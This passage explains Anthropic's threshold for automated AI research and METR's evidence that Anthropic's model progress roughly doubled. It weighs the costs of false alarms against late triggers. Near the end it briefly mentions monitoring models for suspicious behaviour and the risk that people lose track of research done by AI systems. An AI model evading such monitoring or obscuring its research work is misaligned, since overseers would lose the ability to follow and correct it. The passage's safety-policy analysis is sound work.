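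Triggering too early can also delay a release or divert staff from other safety work, and after several false alarms people may stop taking the warnings seriously. If precautions cost F and reaching the danger level unprepared would cost L, the precautions are worth taking when the chance of reaching it before the next test is above F/L. For instance, if precautions cost $50 million and the loss would be $5 billion, a developer should act when the chance is above 1%.

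In May 2025, Anthropic acted on this kind of uncertainty when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. The model had done so much better than its predecessor on key tests that Anthropic could not rule out that it needed them, though the company had not established that it did. Anthropic had already been preparing the safeguards for future models, so a false alarm was less disruptive than if it had needed to stop and build them.

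Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could write new tests and continue training if it concluded after a warning that the old ones had been too cautious. This prevents a badly designed test from blocking development indefinitely, but commercial pressure gives a company a reason to conclude that its tests were too cautious.

### A threshold met by expectation

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold for automated AI research in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. The threshold doesn't depend on a pass rate. It is met if a single model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as before, with two years of normal progress in one. For the second route, it must also be plausible that automated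 research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to even faster progress.

Zinner reports that on November 10, 2026, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had concluded in a published report that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing was about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model.

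Waiting for observations would have made the decision late, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders can't check an expectation very well. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

### METR's evidence

Five days before the decision, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

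| METR's estimate | Speed of progress compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | about 2 times |
| Anthropic's internal capabilities index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval for the index includes 2, so we can't tell from these figures whether Anthropic had already doubled its pace. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

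METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it considered this very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). It also found no bottleneck to progress, such as a shortage of data or computation. But the estimate covers well-specified tasks, and progress on harder-to-grade work may have been slower.

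Much of the evidence remains secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. According to Zinner, the removed material included forecasts for future models, which an outsider would need to judge a decision based on expectations.

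METR had also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

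Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though she did not take part in the investigation or see the secret evidence. She also argued that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, roughly tenfold by her estimate, because progress also depends on computation and new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported an increase of about twelvefold, but such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because the sample was too small and people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

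The case for expecting more acceleration also depends partly on early, incomplete successes. METR understood that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training. But Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which implied that it might soon. Such signs are harder to forecast from than a 10% pass rate, because nobody has published how often the model succeeds or what counts as an attempt.

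A false alarm here would do moderate harm. According to Zinner, Anthropic plans to respond to this threshold by recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, and investing in security and alignment testing. These measures would be useful even if the acceleration turned out to be smaller than expected. A late trigger could leave people unable to follow research that AI systems were increasingly doing themselves. In its November 2 filing, Anthropic said it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
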